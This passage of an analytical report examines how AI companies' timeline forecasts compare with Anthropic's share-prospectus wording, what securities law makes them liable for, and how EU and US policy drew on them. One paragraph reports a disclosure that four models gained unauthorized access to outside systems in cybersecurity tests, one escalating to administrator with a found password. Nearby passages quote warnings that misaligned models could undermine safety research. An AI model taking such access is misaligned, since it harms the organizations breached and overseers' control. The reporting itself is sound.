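A company may also prefer success to accuracy. If it announces a 0.9 chance of reaching the milestone, the actual chance rises to 0.65. The company has overstated the chance by 25 percentage points, but it will be right about two times in three, and most people will remember those times. Scoring rules do not fix this. Under the usual squared-error score, the expected penalty here is 0.2 + 0.1*F*, where *F* is the announced probability, so the penalty is lowest when *F* is 0. The best expected score would go to a forecaster who declared the milestone impossible and so cut its chance to 0.2.

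Warnings can instead make the outcome they predict less likely, because people who hear them act on them. Suppose the chance of some bad outcome is 0.8 − 0.5*F*, where *F* is the forecast probability. A forecast of 0.8 then lowers the chance to 0.4, and the forecaster will probably look like an alarmist even though the warning helped. The AI Futures Project, which allows for a deliberate slowdown, could be judged less accurate for this reason.

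Nobody knows the real value of the 0.5, and it surely differs between predictions. Musk could not make AI smarter than everyone within a year by predicting it. Anthropic could do a lot to raise its own share of AI-written code, and Greenblatt notes that its staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn and to test their product. Anthropic's control over whether powerful AI arrives by its predicted date is somewhere in between. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. If so, Anthropic is spending its investors' money to bring about what it forecast. Sarma and colleagues see some use in this, since a shared timeline can help safety researchers and regulators prepare together, but they warn that labs and forecasters move in the same circles and may repeat one another's mistakes.

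### Whether the speakers mean it

Academics quoted in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) disagree about the companies' motives. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt thinks that businesses have made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their warnings about danger make the public dependent on the companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggests that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for a company that uses them. At the time, more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

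Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation does not require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose researchers' private estimates follow a bell curve centered on the truth, and the most optimistic quarter join the labs. Their average estimate will be about 1.3 standard deviations too optimistic, even though each reports exactly what they believe. Kersting's explanation would lead to the same public statements. Lab staff also see results before anyone else, so some of their optimism may reflect knowledge that others lack.

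A company's spending is better evidence of what it believes than its predictions are, because spending puts money at risk. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic had not bought every chip it could if powerful AI was a year or two away and worth trillions. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but not of how fast customers would pay for it. Companies have to order data centers a year or two ahead. He said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

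The answer is reasonable, since a drug still needs trials even if an AI designs it. It is also convenient, because it is consistent with almost any level of spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion by October 2026. Commitments that large show that its leaders expect enormous revenue, but they could expect that without believing in any particular date for powerful AI.

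But a company can make money when investors believe its forecasts. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned in mid-November to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, so every extra dollar investors would pay per share is worth about $800 million to it, before fees. Sincere executives face this incentive too, and may never feel the need to check an optimistic belief that is so profitable.

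### What follows from a hit

A correct prediction is evidence of a speaker's insight only to the extent that someone with less knowledge would have been more likely to get it wrong. Suppose an expert with insight is right 80 percent of the time, and someone who always predicts fast progress is right 60 percent of the time. One correct prediction raises the odds that the speaker has insight by a factor of only 4/3. Five independent correct predictions raise them by a factor of about 4.2.

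But company predictions are not independent. When AI improves quickly, everyone who predicted fast progress is right at the same time, so five correct predictions are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Amodei's forecast about conversation and OpenAI's about revenue both came true in such a period. Sarma and colleagues add that skill at forecasting short-term, well-defined questions does not guarantee skill at long-term, vague ones, so neither success is much evidence about when powerful AI will arrive.

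A correct prediction is even weaker evidence of honesty. An honest forecaster who gives 70 percent odds should be wrong three times in ten, and one who exaggerates can get lucky or work until the claim comes true. How forecasters treat their misses is better evidence. Amodei told Patel that the prediction about code had come true at Anthropic, leaving out the qualification he had accepted when talking to Benioff, that it was true of many teams. He called the measure weak only after Patel questioned it. Months earlier, Greenblatt had objected more to Amodei's failure to admit the miss than to the forecast itself, partly because Anthropic's safety plans rely on the public trusting what the company reports about its own models.

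Greenblatt asked Anthropic for predictions three to twelve months ahead, with clear resolution criteria, on questions such as which engineering tasks AI will do alone and how much it will speed up the staff. He also suggested putting official figures in documents like the safety reports that accompany new models, because more people check the wording there than in an interview. He made a point of praising executives who make testable forecasts, because he worried that posts like his would discourage them from making any.

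## Anthropic's forecasts in its share prospectus

In 2025 Greenblatt urged Anthropic to publish its claims in documents whose wording people check. Anthropic had to do so on October 26, 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company must file this prospectus before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus much more easily than over an essay, so Anthropic had a strong reason to reconsider what Amodei and his staff had been telling people for years.

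The October document was a public draft. Anthropic stated on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and left the price and the number of shares blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first amendment, of November 2, which added third-quarter results and a sentence about self-improvement. On November 10, Anthropic proposed a price range that valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026).

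Anthropic has since completed the offering, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) gives a first-day closing price of just over $97, so the offering price must have been about $83, above the top of the proposed range.

### Earlier wording and filing wording

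The table compares four earlier claims with their counterparts in the filing. Quotations from the filing come from other reports, mainly Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026), ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Rijo. The claim about losing to rivals is Mowshowitz's paraphrase.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Filing wording | What changed |
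| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | AI will "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases | Numbers dropped, "we believe" and "potentially" added |
| Speed | Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" | Date and defined capability dropped, comparison with electricity and the internet added |
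| Self-improvement | Anthropic, June 2026: "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for | Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it, and "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration | Stronger and nearer |
| Catastrophe | Amodei: a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | "Concerns have been raised" that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Probability dropped, conditions added |

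Amodei's forecast about biology included numbers that could prove it wrong. The filing describes AI that speeds up medicine and "potentially" cures cancer, which is almost impossible to prove wrong because "potentially" allows for no cures at all. Anthropic kept its grand language, though. *What Anthropic’s IPO prospectus reveals* (Nusca, 2026) quotes the founders' aim to "bring forth an age of miracles", and *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same phrase in his pitch in the week the shares went on sale.

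The founders' letter also makes a claim about the present, that Anthropic has "started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude", including a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool. This is probably the enzyme system resembling CRISPR that Anthropic announced in September. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Claims about the present carry more legal risk than visions, since a court could hear evidence on, for example, who found the enzymes first.

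In the passages that ABC News and Turner quote, Anthropic gives no date for powerful AI but says that AI will change the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet". Only weeks earlier, in September, Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the whole internet, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In the filing, Anthropic warns, without giving a date, that what its models can do may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

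In its prospectus, Anthropic became vaguer about extinction and more exact about other catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's earlier estimate of the risk as 10 to 25 percent. The filing says "concerns have been raised" by people inside and outside the company about AI that lacks appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, so Anthropic never says what it believes. This is a fair reading, since the sentence neither endorses nor rejects the concerns.

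Yet the filing also has details that few essays would include. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan quotes a warning that Claude increasingly does the company's research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it. Anthropic added that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

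### The business case for closing the loop

Anthropic used bolder language about self-improvement in its prospectus than it had in *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026. In the post, the company wrote: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." The post's timeline ended with a stage called "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train their own successors, and dated it "20XX?".

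Four months later, by Mowshowitz's account of the filing, Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals unless it closed the loop. Mills notes that Anthropic ties its success largely to having the best models. Anthropic's reasoning is probably that if AI can do the research that produces better models, the first company to do this can improve its models faster than competitors who still depend on people, and sell those models to their customers. A company that didn't try would fall further behind with each generation of models.

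This turns a possible future into a requirement, and Pachocki made nearly the same argument for OpenAI in September. It is a forecast about competition, and it could be wrong, because rivals may copy improvements quickly, as the makers of downloadable models have done, or scarce chips may limit everybody equally. But Anthropic's spending fits the plan. By the November amendment, its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That total is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Rijo says the payments run over about two decades.

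The same event also appears among the risks. Huamani reports that Anthropic warned in September that people might struggle to understand or control AI that speeds up its own development. Ortutay finds the corresponding passage in the filing, where Anthropic warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" and that this could hurt its business. If both passages are right, the company's best commercial outcome and one of its worst safety problems would arrive together.

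Amendment No. 1 brought that moment closer. Based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety framework, which calls for stronger safeguards as capabilities increase. This is the most informative forecast in the quoted parts of the filing, because it refers to a definition written in advance and to internal estimates that outsiders lack. It is still a weak forecast, because "may" gives no probability, "imminently" gives no date, and Anthropic decides whether it has met the definition. METR had already thought it plausible that the models of mid-July crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If that is the same threshold, "may imminently" was somewhat cautious.

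### Ninety-three pages of risk

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors among the filing's 335, or 28 percent. Mills puts the section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's at 15,600. The next longest in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Few people expect quantum computers to end humanity, so the length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reports that an earlier draft, seen by Reuters in September, had 80 pages on risk, 13 fewer than the filing.

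Like Anthropic, SpaceX was selling an AI business in its prospectus, having taken over Musk's xAI in February 2026. It raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus out of more than 250, at most 15 percent, and those pages also covered rockets and satellites. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a prospectus, which implies that SpaceX did not. Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent, close to Amodei's range. The two chief executives have stated similar fears but signed very different documents, and the difference reflects what each company had made its reputation on more than how dangerous its models are.

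Anthropic also warned investors that other people could use its public statements against it in litigation. The worry is realistic because plaintiffs seeking damages often have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and an essay in which the chief executive describes that harm in detail would help them. Liability can therefore have an unwelcome side effect, since a company that says less about its dangers leaves less evidence. But by October, Anthropic could hardly have stopped discussing those dangers. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in September a researcher quit and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. After that, a prospectus that left out extinction would have been hard to defend.

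### Who can sue over a prospectus

The main law is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the 1929 stock market crash. A lawsuit under it has four steps.

1. The investor must have bought shares that the company sold under the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus.
2. The statement must have contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.
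3. The error must have been there when the statement took effect. In Anthropic's case, the October wording matters only where it survived the amendments.
4. The investor does not have to prove that anyone lied. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

An investor who paid $97 a share on the first day, and whose shares are worth $60 when the lawsuit begins, could claim only $23 of the $37 loss, because the law caps the starting point at the offering price of $83. Anthropic could reduce this further by showing that part of the fall had another cause, such as a market slump. In total, buyers could recover at most the $81.3 billion they paid in the offering, which is far more than any penalty Anthropic could have faced over Amodei's 2024 essay.

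The SEC does not vouch for anything in the prospectus, including Anthropic's view of the next decade. Its staff comment on drafts and can ask for clearer disclosure, but the cover of every prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

### How forecasts escape liability

Because a forecast is not yet a fact, courts and Congress have had to decide when a wrong one is misleading. They have given four answers, and a company can often rely on several at once.

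The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a safe harbor from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, the legal term for projections, plans and expectations. It applies if the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The federal appeals court that covers California has read the law to mean that the warnings are enough even if the speaker knew the statement was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which buyers know the company least, so none of the forecasts in Anthropic's S-1 had this protection.

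Judges had developed a similar rule before 1995, called the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, and it still covers first offerings. In a well-known case, the bond prospectus for the Trump Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City said that the owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it did not. A federal appeals court dismissed the bondholders' suit in 1993. It held that the statement could not have misled a reasonable reader, because the prospectus also warned in detail that the casino had no operating history and might not cover its payments.

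The warnings have to be specific, and they cannot describe as a possibility something that has already happened. Facebook had warned that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data when, according to investors, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. An appeals court let those investors sue in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but left it in place. Anthropic's wording fits this rule. According to ABC News, the company says its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Disclosing the hacking incidents was candid, but warning only of what its models *might* do would have exposed Anthropic to the same kind of suit.

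The third answer concerns opinions. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later sued over some of them. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue fact just because it turns out to be mistaken. "We believe" does not protect everything, however. A company can still be liable in three situations:

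- The speaker did not hold the opinion.
- The opinion contains a false fact. "We believe our model is the best because it passed an outside audit" is false if there was no audit.
- The company left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes it is acting legally without having consulted a lawyer.

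The third situation matters most for AI companies because they know so much that outsiders do not. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out the company's central estimate of the speed-up from AI, but the report was not part of the prospectus. If Anthropic had put the public wording into the S-1 as an opinion, investors could have argued that the omission misled them. Anthropic made that argument much harder by citing its internal estimates in the amendment.

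The last answer is puffery, meaning talk so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The phrase "age of miracles" probably qualifies. Courts therefore treat vague statements more leniently than specific ones. That makes sense as a rule about who deserves compensation, but it gives companies a reason to replace forecasts with visions, as Anthropic did with Amodei's numbers for biology. The law did not cause every such change. Amodei had called his figures guesses, and there are good reasons to remove guesses from a document meant to raise $81 billion.

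### What courts did with Tesla's promises

Investors have already tested these categories in court against a company that sold a future AI product. In February 2019, Musk told an interviewer he was certain Tesla's self-driving software would be "feature complete" that year. Years later it still needed driver supervision. Shareholders who had bought between 2019 and 2023 sued Tesla and Musk in San Francisco under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, saying the two had exaggerated how safe and capable the technology was. Under that rule, investors must show that the speaker lied or was extremely reckless.

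On September 30, 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit. Her reasons divide Musk's and Tesla's statements roughly as follows.

| Kind of statement | Treatment | Why the investors lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When cars would drive themselves and what they would be able to do | Projection | The 1995 safe harbor protected it |
| General assurances, such as that safety was paramount | Puffery | Too vague for investors to rely on |
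| How well the existing system performed | Present fact | The investors had not shown that it was false when made, or that the speakers knew |

Only the claims about present performance could have supported a case, and the investors lacked evidence about those claims. They could not easily get it, because plaintiffs in American securities suits usually cannot see internal documents until a judge has let the case go ahead.

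In an earlier case, investors sued Tesla over its 2017 statement that it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, a target it missed by a wide margin. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2021, treating "on track" as part of the projection. It reasoned that almost any target implies that present conditions allow it, so the phrase added no separate claim that could be false. The investors would have had to identify a concrete claim about existing conditions. By this standard, OpenAI's statement that it was "making strong progress" toward an automated researcher would also be part of the forecast.

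Tesla's customers got further in court than its shareholders. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin, also in San Francisco, allowed California drivers who had paid for the self-driving package to sue as a group over Tesla's claim to buyers that its cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. Shareholders and customers both complained that the cars did not drive themselves, but the customers could point to a statement about what was already in the car.

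Anthropic would have a harder time defending itself in court than Tesla did. It cannot use the safe harbor for its prospectus, and investors suing under Section 11 do not have to prove that anyone knew a statement was false. Most of the forecasts quoted above would probably survive a lawsuit anyway, because they begin with "we believe" and are surrounded by specific warnings. The claims with the most legal risk are those about the present, such as claims about biological discoveries, safeguards and the number of customers.

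### What applies to an essay

When Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, Section 11 did not apply because Anthropic was a private company and had no registration statement. Rule 10b-5 does cover private companies, and the SEC charged Theranos, which was also private, with fraud in 2018. But an investor suing a private company under the rule must show that they personally relied on the false statement. Buyers of listed shares usually don't have to prove this, since courts presume that public information affects the market price. A venture fund that read an essay, then studied the accounts and signed a contract listing the company's guarantees, would struggle to show that it had relied on the essay.

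| | Private company's essay | Prospectus for a first share offering | Statement by a listed company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main route for investors | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| Must they prove a lie or extreme recklessness? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must they prove that they relied on it? | Yes | Usually not | Courts usually presume it |
| Does the 1995 safe harbor apply? | No | No | Yes, with warnings or without proof of knowledge |

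The safe harbor does not cover the essay either, because Congress limited it to companies that already report to the SEC, but that protection hardly matters for the essay. Consumer law offers little recourse, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that sell products, and an essay about ending disease does not advertise one. Recruits, officials and readers also act on such essays but have no claim under securities law.

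A company preparing to list its shares must also be careful about publicity, because the 1933 Act forbids offering shares before filing and the SEC counts publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. A company that breaks the rule may have to refund buyers for up to a year. The SEC's Rule 135 allows a bare announcement, and Anthropic (2026) published one on June 1, when it submitted its confidential draft. Anthropic gave no price or share count and stated that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities".

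These limits barely affected Anthropic's forecasts. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that days after the confidential filing, Anthropic published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Another SEC rule protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they do not mention the offering. The June posts, Amodei's warning about the internet and the September figures on Claude's share of research all came at least 39 days before October 26, outside the 30-day period. There is no evidence that anyone timed them that way.

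In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's first share sale. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the founders' remarks statements to investors, subject to liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act.

Now that Anthropic is listed, the rules in the table's last column will apply to Amodei's next essay. Shareholders who lose money could sue over it more easily than before, but he can use the safe harbor if he labels his forecasts and lists how they might fail. He already hedged heavily in 2024, so the main change may be an added paragraph of legal text.

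### Candor or cover

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. The State of AI, a commentary site, gives the best argument for that view. It says existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, because doing so set the company apart from competitors and had no downside. In a prospectus, management makes the same statements to potential investors and is legally liable for them, so they are no longer cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense.

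The argument is right about the liability but wrong about its direction. Investors sue when a company has overstated its prospects or understated its risks, and have little reason to sue over an exaggerated danger. An extra warning therefore costs almost nothing if the shares sell anyway, while a missing one could cost billions, so the law pushes every part of a prospectus toward caution. A confident claim about benefits is more informative in a filing than in an essay, because it got past lawyers who wanted to soften it, while a warning is less informative in a filing. Anthropic's sentence about imminent acceleration is hard to classify because it is legally a warning but would please many investors.

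Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to everybody else, and proposes a second document for the public. A share prospectus is meant to inform investors, and the quoted passages present nearly every danger as a risk to the company. Anthropic warns that an AI disaster could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and that even a disaster caused by a competitor's model could hurt its business through the backlash.

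The risk of human extinction fits badly in a prospectus. If AI has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, Anthropic's shares, a rival's shares and a government bond all lose a quarter of their value, because none of them pays anything after extinction. The risk gives an investor no reason to choose one over another. A cyberattack that bankrupts only Anthropic does affect the choice, so a document written to help people pick investments will cover it in more detail. The shares' 17 percent rise on the first day is therefore not evidence that buyers either dismissed or believed the warning about extinction.

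A risk factor also doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. The company warns that safety may fall behind capability, and that warning weakens any claim shareholders might bring if it does. Mowshowitz thinks the filing also plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is strange for a company founded on that willingness. Turner quotes the founders admitting that protecting the public is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company. They offer governance as the answer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust of people with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors.

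These arrangements are binding, but the public cannot enforce them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The seven founders hold a special share that gives them a 50.1 percent majority of the votes on most matters. By contrast, Google can sue Anthropic if Anthropic does not pay for the $121.3 billion of cloud computing it has agreed to buy.

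## Company timelines in European and American policy

Governments also act on company forecasts, and they cannot sue when a forecast fails. The European Commission drafts the EU's laws and budgets, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, discussed the next long-term budget in a speech on May 20, 2025. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

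She used the forecast as an example when arguing for flexibility. The EU had allocated 90 percent of its current budget in advance, and its flexible funds came to less than 4 percent. She said nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. Her argument holds even if the forecast is wrong, because a rigid seven-year spending plan is a bad idea when the expected date of a technology moves by 24 years within one budget period.

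### Where the Commission got its date

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for the evidence behind the sentence. The Commission eventually cited statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*).

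On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter. The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and warned that repeating them damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. They also wanted the Commission to test such claims in future and seek impartial evidence. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces much of the letter.

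A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said it meant only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planners should prepare for several scenarios.

The spokesperson's reply fits the purpose of the speech. The spokesperson is also right that von der Leyen said "approach", which MLex's summary of the dispute changed to "reach". But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a dated, unhedged forecast, and the spokesperson defended it as if it were a much vaguer remark about the trend.

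### Badly sourced, and roughly right

The signatories had a strong case about the sourcing. All three men profit when governments believe that AI is advancing fast. Their views were also not independent of one another, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and had invested in OpenAI.

The Commission also stated the date more firmly than its sources had. Amodei and Altman had both heavily hedged the dates in their 2024 essays, and Huang had guessed in March 2024 that AI would do well on every human test within five years. Anthropic's own forecast, late 2026 or early 2027, came closest to "next year". But von der Leyen was predicting less, because "approach human reasoning" is a much lower standard than Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

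The lower bar also means that her two dates may not describe the same event. A date around 2050 is close to the median in the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, which was for machines that outperform people at *every* task. If her older date came from research of this kind, she compared it with executives' dates for something easier, and so overstated how much expert opinion had changed.

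The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, would have supported her case for a flexible budget better than a single date. Experts nominated by the EU and 30 countries had helped to prepare it. According to the report, progress could be slow or extremely rapid, and experts disagreed. Academic sources also need checking. Science|Business found that the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, had apparently based a claim about AI and patents on a discredited study, and that the *Nature* article the Commission cited for it did not mention AI's effect on patents.

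The forecast came true, on the ordinary meaning of its words. In 2026 AI models solved famous mathematical problems, which takes reasoning in any everyday sense. They still did long projects under human supervision, so someone who misread her word "approach" as "match people at all reasoning" could call the forecast premature.

The signatories overreached when they called the statement "inaccurate" as well as unscientific. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But Google DeepMind's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, four months before the letter, was some evidence for those predictions, although one contest is narrow evidence. The signatories also faulted the executives for lacking "formal proof", but no forecast can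 be formally proved.

Some of the signatories are cognitive scientists, who can fairly use "reasoning" to mean the way a mind reaches an answer, whether or not the answer is right. By that definition, a correct proof doesn't settle whether a system reasons. But von der Leyen was talking about budgets, and what a system can do matters more to a budget than how it does it.

The forecast's accuracy doesn't justify the Commission's sourcing. The Commission had no method for telling that forecast apart from Musk's failed prediction for 2025, and could as easily have repeated his.

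### What the expectation paid for

Europe's spending on advanced AI predates the speech. Six weeks earlier, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) stated that the next models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" and match human capabilities. The plan gave no source for this claim but used it to justify building AI gigafactories. These are data centers with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, four times as many as the largest public AI supercomputers planned in Europe. Von der Leyen had already announced a fund meant to mobilize €20 billion for up to five of them.

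Three months later, the Commission needed the law changed so that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body that buys Europe's supercomputers, could support gigafactories. Its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) repeated the AGI sentence twice. Officials wrote that the amendment was the only way to fulfil von der Leyen's "political commitment", and that it was too narrow to need an impact assessment, the study that normally examines the case for a new law. The promise had become a requirement, as in van Lente's studies, and officials skipped the step at which somebody might have asked who expected AGI and why.

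The member states' ministers then removed the references to AGI and to matching human capabilities, but kept the requirement for three to four times as many processors. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), the next models are instead expected to bring a leap "towards AI capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks". The ministers may have doubted the forecast, or their lawyers may have disliked an undefined term. The final text came two months after the scientists' letter, but there is no documented link between them. The case for building remained without AGI, so the forecast was probably not essential to it.

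Most of the money is not yet committed. EuroHPC opened the tender for up to seven sites on July 30, 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the headline investment at €30 billion, of which the EU has firmly committed about €1 billion. Member states should match that, which would bring firm public money to about 7 percent of the total. Private companies are to pay for most of the rest. Most of the public money depends on the next long-term budget, which von der Leyen was promoting in her speech and which member states have yet to agree on.

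The timetable is hard to reconcile with a belief that human-level AI was imminent. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites working within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In November it moved one of its two deadlines to February 2027 so that governments could finish their own budget procedures. European procurement is slow whatever officials believe, but the expectation of imminent human-level AI helped to justify the spending and had no visible effect on the schedule.

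Shrishak and Birhane also see the influence of hype in the Commission's Apply AI strategy, which asks organizations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and in the Commission's own chatbot, which will cost about €7 million over three years. Neither depends on AGI, since a ministry could want a chatbot to draft letters. Shrishak and Birhane also mention nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, but those payments predate the speech.

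### What the companies asked Washington for

In February 2025 the White House invited advice on an AI action plan. Anthropic and OpenAI replied in March, each including a claim about the future alongside its requests.

| | Anthropic, March 6 | OpenAI, March 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Claim about the future** | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | American AI "approaches" AGI, and China is determined to overtake it by 2030 |
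| **Energy** | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Special zones with faster permits, and public help with financing |
| **Export controls** | Tighter limits on chips, including some that Nvidia designed for China | Keep the controls, but make it easier for friendly countries to buy American AI |
| **State laws** | No request to override them | Relief from 781 state bills for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government |

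Anthropic's policy requests depend heavily on when it expects advanced AI to arrive. It wants fifty gigawatts of power capacity added in two years, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors, which would make little sense for a technology due in 2040. The case for chip controls also depends on timing. They slow Chinese developers at first but also push China to make its own chips, so they are most useful if the decisive years come before those chips are ready.

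OpenAI's request on state laws depends on the race with other countries rather than on a timeline for AGI. Fifty sets of rules would burden a company whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2040, but the burden matters more if a rival country is close behind. OpenAI used the same reasoning on copyright, writing that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies could not claim fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

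Both companies stood to gain from what they asked for. Tighter chip controls would have reduced Nvidia's sales and held back some of Anthropic's competitors, while costing Anthropic little.

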